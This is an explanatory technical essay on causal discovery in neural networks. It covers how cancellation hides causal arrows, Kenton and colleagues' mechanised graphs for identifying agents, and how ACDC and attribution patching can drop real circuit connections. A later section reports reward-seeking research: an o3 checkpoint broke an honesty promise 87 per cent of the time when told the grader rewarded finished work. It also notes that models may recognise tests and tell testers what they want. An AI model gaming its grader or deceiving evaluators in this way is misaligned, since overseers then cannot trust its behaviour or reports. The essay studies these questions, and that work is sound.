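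The algorithm can miss arrows even when the coin is measured. Suppose we measure N and W is also a fair coin when nobody sets it. Intervening on either one alone then leaves the distribution of V unchanged, so the algorithm initially draws no arrow into V. The closure adds none, and the algorithm never performs the experiment that sets both. The leave-one-out test would find both arrows, because changing either variable with the other fixed always changes V. Marx and colleagues designed a weaker assumption, 2-adjacency faithfulness, to allow for such exclusive-or links in passive data.

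Eberhardt's model D illustrates another difficulty, which hidden common causes add. The algorithm tests the arrow from x to z by fixing y and comparing the case where x is left alone with the case where x is set. Each row of the table shows one choice of fixed values.

| y set to | x set to | P(z = 1) with only y set | P(z = 1) with both set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | arrow deleted |
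| 0 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | arrow deleted |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7775 | arrow kept |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | arrow deleted |

With y = 0, x has no effect on z. The last row fails because of the hidden variable u. When nobody sets x, it is 0 in half the cases, which ought to make z = 1 less likely. But x = 0 usually occurs together with u = 0, which makes z = 1 more likely and exactly cancels the decrease. Comparing x = 0 with x = 1 directly, while holding y at 1, would reveal the arrow. Mazaheri and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming causal sufficiency, and they list cancellation due to hidden common causes as a limitation.

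### Twelve heads in parallel

Suppose an early component A of a transformer can affect a later component C only through a layer of 12 parallel attention heads. The 12 paths share no intermediate variable, so k is at least 12. To show that A has no direct arrow to C, a researcher must fix all 12 heads and change A, setting 13 values at once.

In a real transformer, the residual stream usually also carries A's output directly to C. Suppose a researcher fixes only 11 heads, and the remaining head adds 0.5 to C for each unit of A while the direct connection subtracts 0.5. Changing A then has no effect on C, and the researcher might wrongly delete the arrow from A to C. Mazaheri and colleagues' algorithm would not run this incomplete test and would keep the arrow.

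The number of interventions needed to isolate a direct connection grows quickly in a whole model. In GPT-2 Small, 132 heads and 11 perceptrons lie between a first-layer head and the last perceptron, and each provides a separate path. Isolating the direct connection therefore means fixing all 143 components and changing the first-layer head.

Holding the other components fixed would be infeasible in a cell, but in a network it takes only one forward pass. Choosing the values to fix them at is harder, because any fixed component could block the effect being tested. Trying just two values for each of the 12 heads requires 2¹² = 4,096 settings to test one arrow. Doing the same for 143 components would require 2¹⁴³ settings, which is impossible to run.

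A researcher could use a single blocking variable, the residual stream after the 12 heads, since everything A contributes to C must pass through it. But with the residual stream in the graph, A cannot have a direct arrow to C.

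## Finding agents by changing mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues developed the leave-one-out procedure to find out which parts of a system are agents and what those agents want. They propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would charge different prices if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, however well it fits, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

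### Mechanisms as variables

Kenton and colleagues represent such changes with a mechanised causal graph, a variant of the mechanised games in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion, such as which way a mouse turns. Each has a mechanism variable for how it responds to its causes, such as the mouse's decision rule. Causal models usually assume that changing one mechanism does not change the others. In a mechanised graph, arrows can run between mechanisms, and an arrow into a decision rule means that the rule adapts to changes in the mechanism the arrow comes from.

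Suppose experimenters put a mouse in the same small maze many times. If they push it to the left once, after it has learned what to do, they are intervening on an object-level variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. If they change the maze in every run, including the ones the mouse learns from, they are intervening on a mechanism. They can then find the mouse's new decision rule by watching many runs after it has finished learning.

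### The mouse and the cheese

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility U of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

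If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the chance is (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.3. The advantage of going right is the difference, (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.4 here.

| p (no slip) | q (cheese on right) | Advantage of going right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.4 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.1 | right |
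| 0.75 | 0.1 | −0.4 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | −0.4 | left |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | tie |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | tie |

Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.6 shrinks the advantage of going right, but right is still the best choice, so a mouse that always makes the best choice keeps the same policy. An experimenter who tried only 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would see no response and might conclude that the mouse doesn't care where the cheese is. Lowering q to 0.1 would change the mouse's policy, which would show that it does care.

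At p = 0.5, no change in q can alter which choice is best, because two effects cancel. The advantage of going right is p(2q − 1) from the occasions when the mouse keeps its footing, minus (1 − p)(2q − 1) from those when it slips. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, these contribute +0.4 and −0.4. The experimenter has to change the ice first to see the mouse respond to the cheese. A limited set of tests can therefore miss the arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision rule, even when each test is a perfect experiment.

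### How the algorithms label decisions and utilities

The mouse also responds to the ice, since lowering p from 0.75 to 0.25 makes left the better choice. But it cares about the ice only because slipping affects its chance of getting the cheese. To separate goals from means, Kenton and colleagues define terminal edges. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests:

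- V's mechanism still responds to W's after the experimenter stops W from affecting anything downstream.
- V's mechanism no longer responds after the experimenter stops V from affecting anything downstream.

The experimenter could stop the mouse's position from affecting anything by giving the mouse cheese half the time, wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the ice, so the arrow from the ice's mechanism fails the first test and is not terminal. The arrow from the cheese's mechanism passes the first test because nothing lies downstream of U. For the second test, the experimenter could place the mouse at random, regardless of what it chooses. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the cheese's location, so this arrow passes the second test too and is terminal.

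Algorithm 1 runs the leave-one-out procedure on all the object-level and mechanism variables, then applies these tests to every arrow between mechanisms. Algorithm 2 turns the result into a game graph. It labels a variable a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. In the example, D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable.

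Mechanism arrows can show an incentive that a game graph does not. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that is rewarded for the clicks that a model of its user predicts, rather than for actual clicks. An earlier analysis had concluded that this system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if its designers fit the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, which changes the recommender's policy. The leave-one-out procedure shows this influence as one arrow from people's reactions to the user model and another from the model to the policy. It finds no direct arrow from reactions to policy because it holds the user model fixed when it tests for one.

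### What Theorem 1 assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their Algorithms 1 and 2 together return the true game graph for any system that satisfies five assumptions (Theorem 1).

| Assumption | Content | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one of each | Excludes agents that the algorithms would miss or merge |
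| 2 | Every agent chooses optimally in every situation, after any change of mechanisms | Stands in for the faithfulness assumption, with help from Assumption 5 |
| 3 | An agent breaks ties between equally good decision rules in a fixed order | Excludes false edges |
| 4 | Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges | Excludes false edges that would turn other variables into decisions |
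| 5 | Experimenters can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its direct causes | Guarantees access |

A mouse could want cheese but, out of habit, always go right. The leave-one-out procedure would then correctly draw no arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule. The game graph would still be wrong, because it would not show that the mouse wants cheese. Assuming optimal play rules this out, because it requires that an agent's goals show up in its behaviour whenever they affect the best choice. The faithfulness assumption similarly requires that causes show up as dependences in the data.

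Optimal play is enough only if the experimenter can change which choice is best. The proof of Theorem 1 does this using the experimenter's power to install any mechanism. The experimenter makes every variable on a path from the decision D to the utility U copy the one before it, so that U equals D, and makes everything else ignore D. An optimal agent then chooses 1. If the experimenter reverses the last copying step, so that U equals 1 − D, the agent switches to 0. For the mouse, this amounts to removing the ice and moving the cheese from always right to always left. The advantage of going right falls from 1 to −1, so an optimal mouse switches to going left.

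This power can partly make up for imperfect play. Suppose a lazy mouse changes direction only if doing so raises its chance of finding the cheese by more than 0.6. At p = 0.75, changing direction raises that chance by at most 0.5, so the mouse doesn't respond when the cheese moves. Without the ice, it does. Setting mechanisms separately also helps when two goals cancel. A mouse that wants cheese and water equally won't respond if an experimenter swaps the cheese on its right with the water on its left, but it will if only one of them moves.

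Fixed tie-breaking stops an agent from switching rules for no reason, which could be mistaken for a response. It also keeps the algorithm from missing a real decision. When the experimenter stops the mouse's choice from affecting anything, all its decision rules become equally good. If the mouse still changed its rule when the cheese moved, the arrow would fail the second test and lose its terminal label, so the algorithm would no longer identify the mouse's choice as a decision.

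Assumption 4 seems closer to a stipulation than an empirical claim. The definition counts a system as an agent if it adapts in this way, and the assumption adds that only agents adapt this way.

Kenton and colleagues describe Assumptions 2 to 5 as more benign than the first, but requiring a trained system to play optimally in every situation is demanding. They give weaker conditions under which the algorithm still finds every decision, though it may also label other variables as decisions. These conditions still require that some available change alters the agent's best policy, that the agent can respond to it, and that the goal matters enough to shape its behaviour.

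*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability instead of a lack of goals. Its experiments therefore begin with ordinary capability tests of an agent in a grid, then change the grid. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that resembled a goal affected its behaviour. In terms of Theorem 1, such cues can create false edges, and a lack of ability can hide true ones.

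### Shared goals and indirect influence

Kenton and colleagues report two cases that break Assumption 1. In one, a robot assists a human and both have the same utility, but only the human directly observes their own preferences. Algorithm 1 finds the right arrows, but Algorithm 2 assigns all the decisions to a single agent because the shared utility connects them.

In the other case, an agent's utility is not downstream of its own decision. Suppose a government will pay a firm a subsidy next year, and the firm decides how much to produce this year. The subsidy affects the firm's profit, and the firm's output affects the government's popularity. The payment comes too late to affect this year's output, so no object-level path leads from the government's decision to its popularity. But the government's rule for setting subsidies does affect the output, because the firm plans around that rule.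 The algorithm would label the government's decision and utility as chance variables, and so fail to identify it as an agent. This error comes from the labelling, and more experiments would not fix it if, as Kenton and colleagues believe, the mechanised graph is already correct.

### The same thermometer, three labels

The labels also depend on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues give an example with three variables: a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the thermometer is a chance variable. The blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility, because the designer would have drawn a different blueprint for a different temperature scale. If a modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes a decision aimed at correct readings. If the modeller leaves out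 correctness instead, the thermometer becomes a utility, and the blueprint is a decision aimed at producing that kind of thermometer.

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In a common design for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model of this design contains two agents with different utilities, while a coarser one contains a single agent that seeks reward. In a discussion of Kenton and colleagues' paper, one author expected that merging variables would change the number of agents but not whether there were any.

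In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) build on Kenton and colleagues' point. They claim that a system can appear to contain an agent under one plausible choice of variables but not under another. They argue that where an agent's boundary lies, what counts as its goal and what counts as adaptation also depend on this choice. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work. But the algorithm can clearly miss an agent when a modeller drops variables, because a model that contains a decision and nothing downstream of it has no terminal edges. A finding that a system contains no agent therefore holds only for the variables in the model.

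### What makes a variable a mechanism?

The algorithms also need to know which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues never define what counts as a mechanism. They describe a mouse that sees which side the cheese is on, moves, and gets the cheese or doesn't. The algorithm finds no agent if the modeller labels nothing as a mechanism, but it finds one if the modeller redraws essentially the same causal model with mechanism variables. Ryan Carey had raised a similar problem in a comment on a summary by Kenton and colleagues, asking whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy.

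Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, replied that repetition gives a natural way to separate mechanisms from object-level variables. Suppose a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines. The gambler's policy in round 2 depends on which machine they chose in round 1 and what it paid. If we leave these first-round values out of the model, an arrow runs directly from the machines' payout mechanism to the gambler's policy. Mechanisms are whatever carries over between rounds, and object-level variables are what happens within a round.

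This answer works well for systems that learn over many similar rounds, but it doesn't help with a one-off decision. It also doesn't fit agents that can change their policy after a single event, as Roman Leventov pointed out in another discussion of Kenton and colleagues. For such an agent, an event within a round can change a mechanism before the round ends.

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the algorithm gives a yes-or-no answer although goal-directedness seems to come in degrees, that it requires the agent's utility to be a variable in the model already, and that it is theoretical rather than practical. Everitt largely accepted the last point in the earlier discussion. He said the experiment was valuable mainly because someone could run it in principle, which helps make informal arguments precise. Nobody appears to have run the full procedure on a trained network since.

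### Why access to activations is not enough

This method requires knowing which decision rule a network would have learned if its actions had affected the world differently. Full interventional access to the trained network doesn't show this, and neither does reading its weights. Patching activations shows only how the existing rule turns an input into an action, and editing the weights installs a different rule, which may not be the one the network would have learned.

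A network with frozen weights usually won't adapt to such a change. Kenton and colleagues compare it to a thermostat, which would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if the heater had started to cool the room. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so they and the thermostat together count as an agent. Likewise, a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent by this definition, but the training process that produced it is. To test for an arrow into the policy, researchers generally have to change the environment and retrain the network.

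For the mouse, even the simplest version of the procedure takes 16 training runs. The mouse's position can depend on its choice in four deterministic ways (always left, always right, the same side or the opposite side), and the cheese can depend on the mouse's position in four ways. The number of runs grows exponentially as variables are added, as it does for tests on activations. Someone who already knows the object-level graph needs far fewer runs, because they can directly install the copying and reversing mechanisms from the proof.

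Training also varies at random, so two runs in the same environment can produce different policies if they start from different initial weights. One changed policy is therefore weak evidence that the environment caused the change. Suppose researchers train three networks in each of two environments, and all three go right in one and left in the other. If the environment made no difference, three right-going and three left-going networks would still separate by environment 10 per cent of the time. With four networks in each environment, the figure falls to about 3 per cent.

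Reusing the same random seed, which solved the problem of the hidden coin, doesn't solve this one. A trivial change, such as a different wall colour, can alter every later step of training and reverse a nearly balanced choice. Reusing the seed can show that the change caused the switch, but the switch is not an adaptation to new consequences. It violates both optimal play and fixed tie-breaking.

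Incomplete training causes another problem. Kenton and colleagues measure a decision rule only after learning has converged, and note that an exact measurement would need infinitely many games. A half-trained mouse might go right 95 per cent of the time at q = 0.9 and 75 per cent at q = 0.6, because it learns a small advantage more slowly. That difference would reveal an arrow that optimal play hides. But incomplete training can also make the mouse respond when its choice affects nothing. Simple training methods reinforce whatever the mouse did just before a reward, so more frequent cheese can make an arbitrary habit form sooner. The arrow from the cheese's mechanism would then fail the second test for a terminal edge.

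MacDermott and colleagues offer a measure that works on a frozen policy. It is how much better we can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a given goal, with any level of competence, than by guessing at random. The mouse in their example scores 0.19 if it moves towards the visible cheese 80 per cent of the time, and 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, if it always does.

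The measure avoids retraining, but it describes behaviour only in the situations tested. A mouse that follows a light would score just as highly for seeking cheese if the light always shone beside the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish real goals from such coincidences.

### Telling a system about the change

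People can adapt without retraining. If we tell someone that a shop has moved, they walk to the new address. Everitt suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that adapt by themselves rather than inheriting their agency from the process that made them. A language model with frozen weights might qualify if it changes its behaviour when its prompt describes a change. A mechanism intervention would then require only a new prompt.

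Such a system does have to find out about the change. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests language-model agents in environments that change partway through. In 36.3 per cent of eligible episodes, the agents gave identical assessments of the environment before and after the change. For GPT-6-Luna, the figure was 65.6 per cent. An experimenter who saw no change in these agents' policies could not conclude that the agents had no goals, because they may not have noticed the change in their environment.

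Even explicitly telling a model what its work will lead to may not change its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven language models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Each task came with two prompts that differed only in the outcome promised for success, such as saving a certain number of lives in a particular country. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome compared the two pieces of work. The paper reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. Under optimal play, a lack of response would suggest that the outcome is not among a model's goals, but the model may also have doubted the promise or already been doing its best.

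Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoid relying on prompts because of similar problems. They wanted to know whether models try to score well with the automated grader used in training or to do what their developers intend. The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. A prompt could describe a different grader, but a model might disbelieve the prompt, or recognise it as a test and respond with whatever it thinks the tester wants.

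They therefore change a model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe what the grader and another authority prefer. They train two copies with the preferences swapped and compare their behavior. This is close to a mechanism intervention on the grader, but it changes only the model's beliefs about grading. Each copy trains on about 20 million tokens, which takes far less compute than training a model from scratch.

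One experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. The task forced each model to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the work. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished work, and 9 per cent after reading that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The decision rule responded to beliefs about the grader, and did so much more strongly in the later version.

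Early attempts at this method also changed beliefs that they were supposed to leave alone. When the documents described what a single authority wanted, models inferred that other authorities wanted it too. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must endorse it. Documents that gave the two authorities opposite preferences solved this. Højmark and colleagues then tested the method on models that they had trained to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

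A missing response is still hard to interpret. In some settings the models rarely recalled what they had read, which might be the only reason they ignored the grader's preferences. The documents can also have large side effects. In the earlier version of o3, both sets made broken promises much rarer, probably by drawing attention to honesty, so only the difference between the two copies is evidence about the grader's influence.

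Access to activations becomes useful again if a model adapts by consulting an internal representation of its situation. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5, in which researchers altered activations to counteract the model's representation of its grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which shows that the representation affects what the model does. To find out whether the representation would follow a real change in the grading, researchers would still have to change the grading, or at least what the model believes about it.

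## How pruning thresholds drop real connections

The exhaustive leave-one-out test is infeasible for language models, so circuit researchers measure or estimate each connection's effect with the other connections held at one setting. They then delete the connections whose effects fall below a pruning threshold. This removes connections that do almost nothing, but it also removes some with large effects that happen to cancel in the quantity measured.

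### The ACDC algorithm

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which automated a search for circuits that researchers had previously done by hand. ACDC takes a set of paired prompts, a threshold τ and a graph of the model whose nodes are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. Each head has three inputs, its query, key and value, which determine which positions it attends to and what it copies from them. Counting connections to each of these inputs separately gives GPT-2 Small about 32,000 connections instead of about 10,000.

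Each pair consists of a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that does not. A standard task is indirect object identification, or IOI. A clean prompt might be "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "John". The corrupted prompt has three different names, so it doesn't point to any one of them. ACDC then works as follows:

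1. Start with the full graph, and store every activation from the corrupted prompts.
2. Go through the components in order from the output back to the input.
3. For each component, take each connection into it in turn.
4. Run the clean prompts, but send the corrupted value along this connection and along every connection deleted so far.
5. Measure how far the predictions now differ from those of the full model.
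6. If the difference has risen by less than τ, delete the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.

ACDC measures the difference in predictions with the KL divergence. If the full model gives each possible next token probability p and the reduced graph gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and positive otherwise. If G is the full model and H is what remains of the graph, ACDC deletes a connection when D(G‖H without the connection) − D(G‖H) is less than the threshold τ.

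This difference can be negative, so the rule also deletes any connection whose removal improves the match. Pruning starts from the full model, which has a divergence of zero, so the changes from all the deletions add up to the divergence of the final circuit.

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI in 8 minutes on one graphics processor, without separating queries, keys and values, but some larger runs took several hours. Faster methods have since largely replaced ACDC. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate every connection's effect at once and keeps the connections with the highest scores. Edge Pruning gives every connection an adjustable gate, trains the gates together to match the model with few connections, then rounds each gate to open or closed. DiscoGP also trains gates, but requires the circuit to work with everything outside it set to zero. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*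 (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods with trained gates tend to outperform ACDC.

ACDC is still used as a baseline. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) runs it alongside Edge Pruning and a refined version of edge attribution patching, and Makou and colleagues used it to extract their 75 circuits. Each of the newer methods also has a threshold below which it drops connections.

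### Three kinds of cancellation

Effects can cancel within a component, as the two effects of x on y do in the worked example. Patching one connection at a time separates the two effects, so ACDC keeps both x → h and x → y.

This protects only the connections that leave x. Suppose x copies its value from an earlier component a. Patching the connection from a to x changes x for every component that reads it. This leaves y the same, so ACDC deletes the connection, and nothing in the circuit then carries information from the prompt to x. In their main IOI circuit, Conmy and colleagues also removed every connection that was not on a path from the input. That step would remove x → h and x → y too, even though ACDC had kept both when it tested them individually.

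Effects can also cancel across prompts, as they did for the component that helped with plural verbs and hurt with singular ones. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that this was frequent on IOI in models with up to 12 billion parameters. For each component, they divided the size of the summed effect by the sum of the sizes of the effects on individual prompts, and subtracted the result from 1. Effects of +3 and −1, for example, give 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. KL divergence avoids this cancellation when a researcher patches the intact model, because the divergence is never negative on any prompt.

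The remaining kind of cancellation occurs across deletions. For small changes, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the shift in the model's output scores, so we can use the squared shift in its place. Suppose the threshold is 0.02 and two connections contribute +0.1 and −0.2 to the output.

| Tested first | First test | Second test | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | Output shifts by −0.1, cost 0.01, deleted | Shift goes from −0.1 to +0.1, cost 0, deleted | Neither |
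| −0.2 | Output shifts by +0.2, cost 0.04, kept | Output shifts by −0.1, cost 0.01, deleted | −0.2 |

In the intact model, deleting the connection that contributes −0.2 would raise the divergence by 0.04, twice the threshold. But when ACDC tests the connections in the first order, it deletes this one because the divergence doesn't rise at all. If earlier deletions have shifted the output by e, and the next would shift it by d, the divergence rises by (e + d)² − e² = d² + 2ed. In the intact model e is zero, so only the connection's own effect counts. After the first deletion, e = −0.1 and d = 0.2, so the rise is 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.

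The real connection can even look harmful. If the first connection had contributed +0.14, deleting it would have raised the divergence to 0.0196, just under the threshold, and deleting the second would then have lowered the divergence to 0.0036.

Neither of the earlier safeguards helps, because the example already uses single-connection patching and only one prompt. Circuit faithfulness doesn't reveal the mistake either, because both final circuits have a divergence of 0.01. The one that omits the larger connection looks better because it is smaller.

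Errors in the same direction have the opposite effect. If three connections each contribute +0.1, deleting the first raises the squared error by 0.01, but deleting a second would raise it by another 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. ACDC therefore deletes whichever connection it tests first and keeps the other two, although all three do the same thing.

### What ACDC found and missed

The best-known result for ACDC comes from the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with 18 or a higher number. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the hand-found circuit.

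This is good evidence that ACDC can avoid irrelevant connections, but weaker evidence that it finds the relevant ones. Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction of the hand-found circuit has 262 connections, and ACDC left out at least 194 of them. Many of the omitted connections may not matter, because the reconstruction generally joins every component in one group to every component in the next.

The run also used a different metric from KL divergence, the difference in probability between correct and incorrect years, with a threshold of 0.01585. Over a range of thresholds, ACDC's agreement with the hand-found circuit was 0.46 with this metric and 0.85 with KL, where 1 is perfect agreement.

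On IOI, ACDC had trouble finding negative heads, which lower the score of the correct name. Researchers often measure performance on this task by the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect names. Removing a negative head widens this gap, so a rule that favors a wide gap deletes the head. With this measure, ACDC found no negative heads at any threshold. Some of the resulting circuits had a logit difference above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

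KL divergence penalises both overconfident and underconfident predictions. With KL and a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all from the hand-found circuit of 26, but none was a negative head. The negative heads appeared only when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.00398. ACDC then kept 443 connections, involving many heads that the earlier study had not reported.

Deletions that cancel each other out may be part of the reason. At a high threshold, ACDC deletes many connections that support the correct name, which leaves the circuit underconfident. Removing a negative head then brings the prediction back towards the full model's. The negative heads' effects may also be too small to pass the higher threshold. The published runs don't distinguish between these explanations.

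A smaller model, which completes the documentation of Python functions, provides a clearer example of a weak but real contributor. It has four layers of attention heads and 1,377 connections. At a threshold of 0.095, ACDC kept 34 connections and missed a head that researchers had judged helpful but not essential when they studied the model by hand. At 0.005, it kept 258 connections, including some to this head, and the circuit's divergence from the model fell from 1.2 to 0.33.

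Conmy and colleagues warn that the hand-found circuits they use as ground truth probably contain unnecessary connections and miss important ones, and the same comparison shows why. ACDC found one head that the earlier researchers had left out of the circuit they evaluated but later added, while two heads in that circuit turned out to be irrelevant on these prompts. An extra connection in ACDC's output may therefore be real, and ACDC and the hand-found circuit may both be wrong where they agree.

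They also noticed that the order of testing affected one of their results, for a two-layer model that repeats sequences from earlier in a text. Chen and colleagues tested this further on IOI in GPT-2, keeping the threshold at 0.00398 and changing only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer. The circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 connections appeared in all of them, and 608 appeared in at least one. Whether ACDC includes a connection can therefore depend on how the heads within a layer are numbered, which is arbitrary.

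Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that many different circuits can support the same behaviour. We would also expect this if deletions offset one another, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

### False negatives in gradient-based patching

Exact patching becomes impractical in large models. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 2022 language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch, and each needs its own forward pass. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes gradients. For an activation a, with value a′ on the other prompt, the estimate is (a′ − a) × the gradient of the output measure with respect to a. Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to connections.

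This estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the activation. Kramár and colleagues identify two common ways it produces false negatives, which are important components with estimates near zero.

Saturation is one reason attribution patching can miss real connections. An attention weight can't exceed 1, so when it is already close to 1, small changes to the score behind it have almost no effect. For example, if a head can attend to only two positions, with scores of 6 and 0, and a patch changes the 6 to −1, the weight on that position falls from 0.998 to 0.269. The gradient at 6 is only about 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.017 instead of 0.73. To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network.

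The other is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of 1. If attribution patching overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimate is −9.9, and the estimated total falls to 0.1, a tenth of its true value. This can easily push the component below a threshold, even though the true effects don't cancel completely.

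GradDrop corrects this by repeating the estimate once for each layer while blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the results and divides by one less than the number of layers. Suppose the whole indirect effect in a 12-layer model passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The absolute values add up to 11, and dividing by 11 gives 1. This makes the component much harder to overlook, although the exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, since the same calculation for 36 layers gives about 0.38.

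To check that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues looked at the worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected among the neurons of a 12-billion-parameter model. They compared direct with total effects on a single pair of prompts about cities and countries. In two of the three cases, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total, so the indirect effects must have been large and opposite in sign. The third neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain its false negative. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the near-cancellations depended on the particular prompt pair.

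They also offer a diagnostic for components that still score low. It patches random subsets of components and compares the average effect of subsets with and without a given component. A statistical test gives an upper limit on the effects that the estimates could have missed. The method assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up, which is least reliable where components interact strongly. It also measures only total effects, so a component whose direct and indirect effects cancel exactly would still appear unimportant.

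Later tests of attribution patching have had mixed results. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied five families of language model with up to 9 billion parameters. They trace most of the error to nonlinear steps later in the network rather than at the patched component. The curvature of the output measure, which is how quickly its gradient changes, was 2 to 66 times the curvature predicted from the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore consider earlier fixes, including those of Kramár and colleagues, incomplete.

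Their correction adds half the curvature along the patch direction and requires one more backward pass. For large changes they divide the patch into smaller steps, and with five steps they reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. Large changes need these extra steps because a single-step correction can remain far off. In the attention example, it moves the estimate of the fall only from 0.017 to about 0.077, still far from 0.73.

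Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the curvature correction divided by the size of the original estimate. A score near or above 1 is a warning. If the missing 0.9 in the +10 and −9 example came entirely from curvature, the score would be 0.9/0.1 = 9. The score is less informative when the estimate is close to zero. A component with an estimate of 0.0001 and a correction of 0.001 scores 10, although both numbers are negligible. For such cases, they recommend checking limits on the absolute error.

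In some models, the errors may be concentrated in few enough components to fix by hand. In a GPT-2 experiment in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error. Patching those four exactly would remove most of it, if the researcher can identify them in advance.

In other models, the estimates may be almost unrelated to the exact effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two in models that control robots. In one of these, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089 and not statistically significant, so a threshold applied to those estimates would have selected components almost at random.

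### What a pruning threshold assumes

ACDC removes a connection if doing so raises the average divergence by less than τ, with all earlier deletions in place. Concluding that the connection doesn't matter to the behaviour requires the assumption that removing any connection that does matter would raise the average divergence by at least τ at that point.

ACDC's assumption resembles the strong version of faithfulness that Uhler and colleagues studied, in which every dependence must exceed a minimum λ. Both assumptions rule out weak effects as well as cancellation. ACDC's is easier to meet in one respect, because it concerns the result of an intervention, so hidden common causes can't mask the effect as they can in passive data. But it has to hold in each damaged network that the algorithm creates. The connection that contributed −0.2 satisfies the assumption in the intact model, where removing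 it worsens the metric by 0.04, but violates it after the algorithm deletes one other connection. Whether the assumption is true therefore depends on the order in which the algorithm tests connections as well as on the network.

Methods that score every connection once, such as edge attribution patching, instead rely on the assumption that each important connection's estimated effect in the intact model is above the cut-off. The results don't depend on the order in which connections are tested, but the estimates must be accurate, and the scores don't account for how connections act together.

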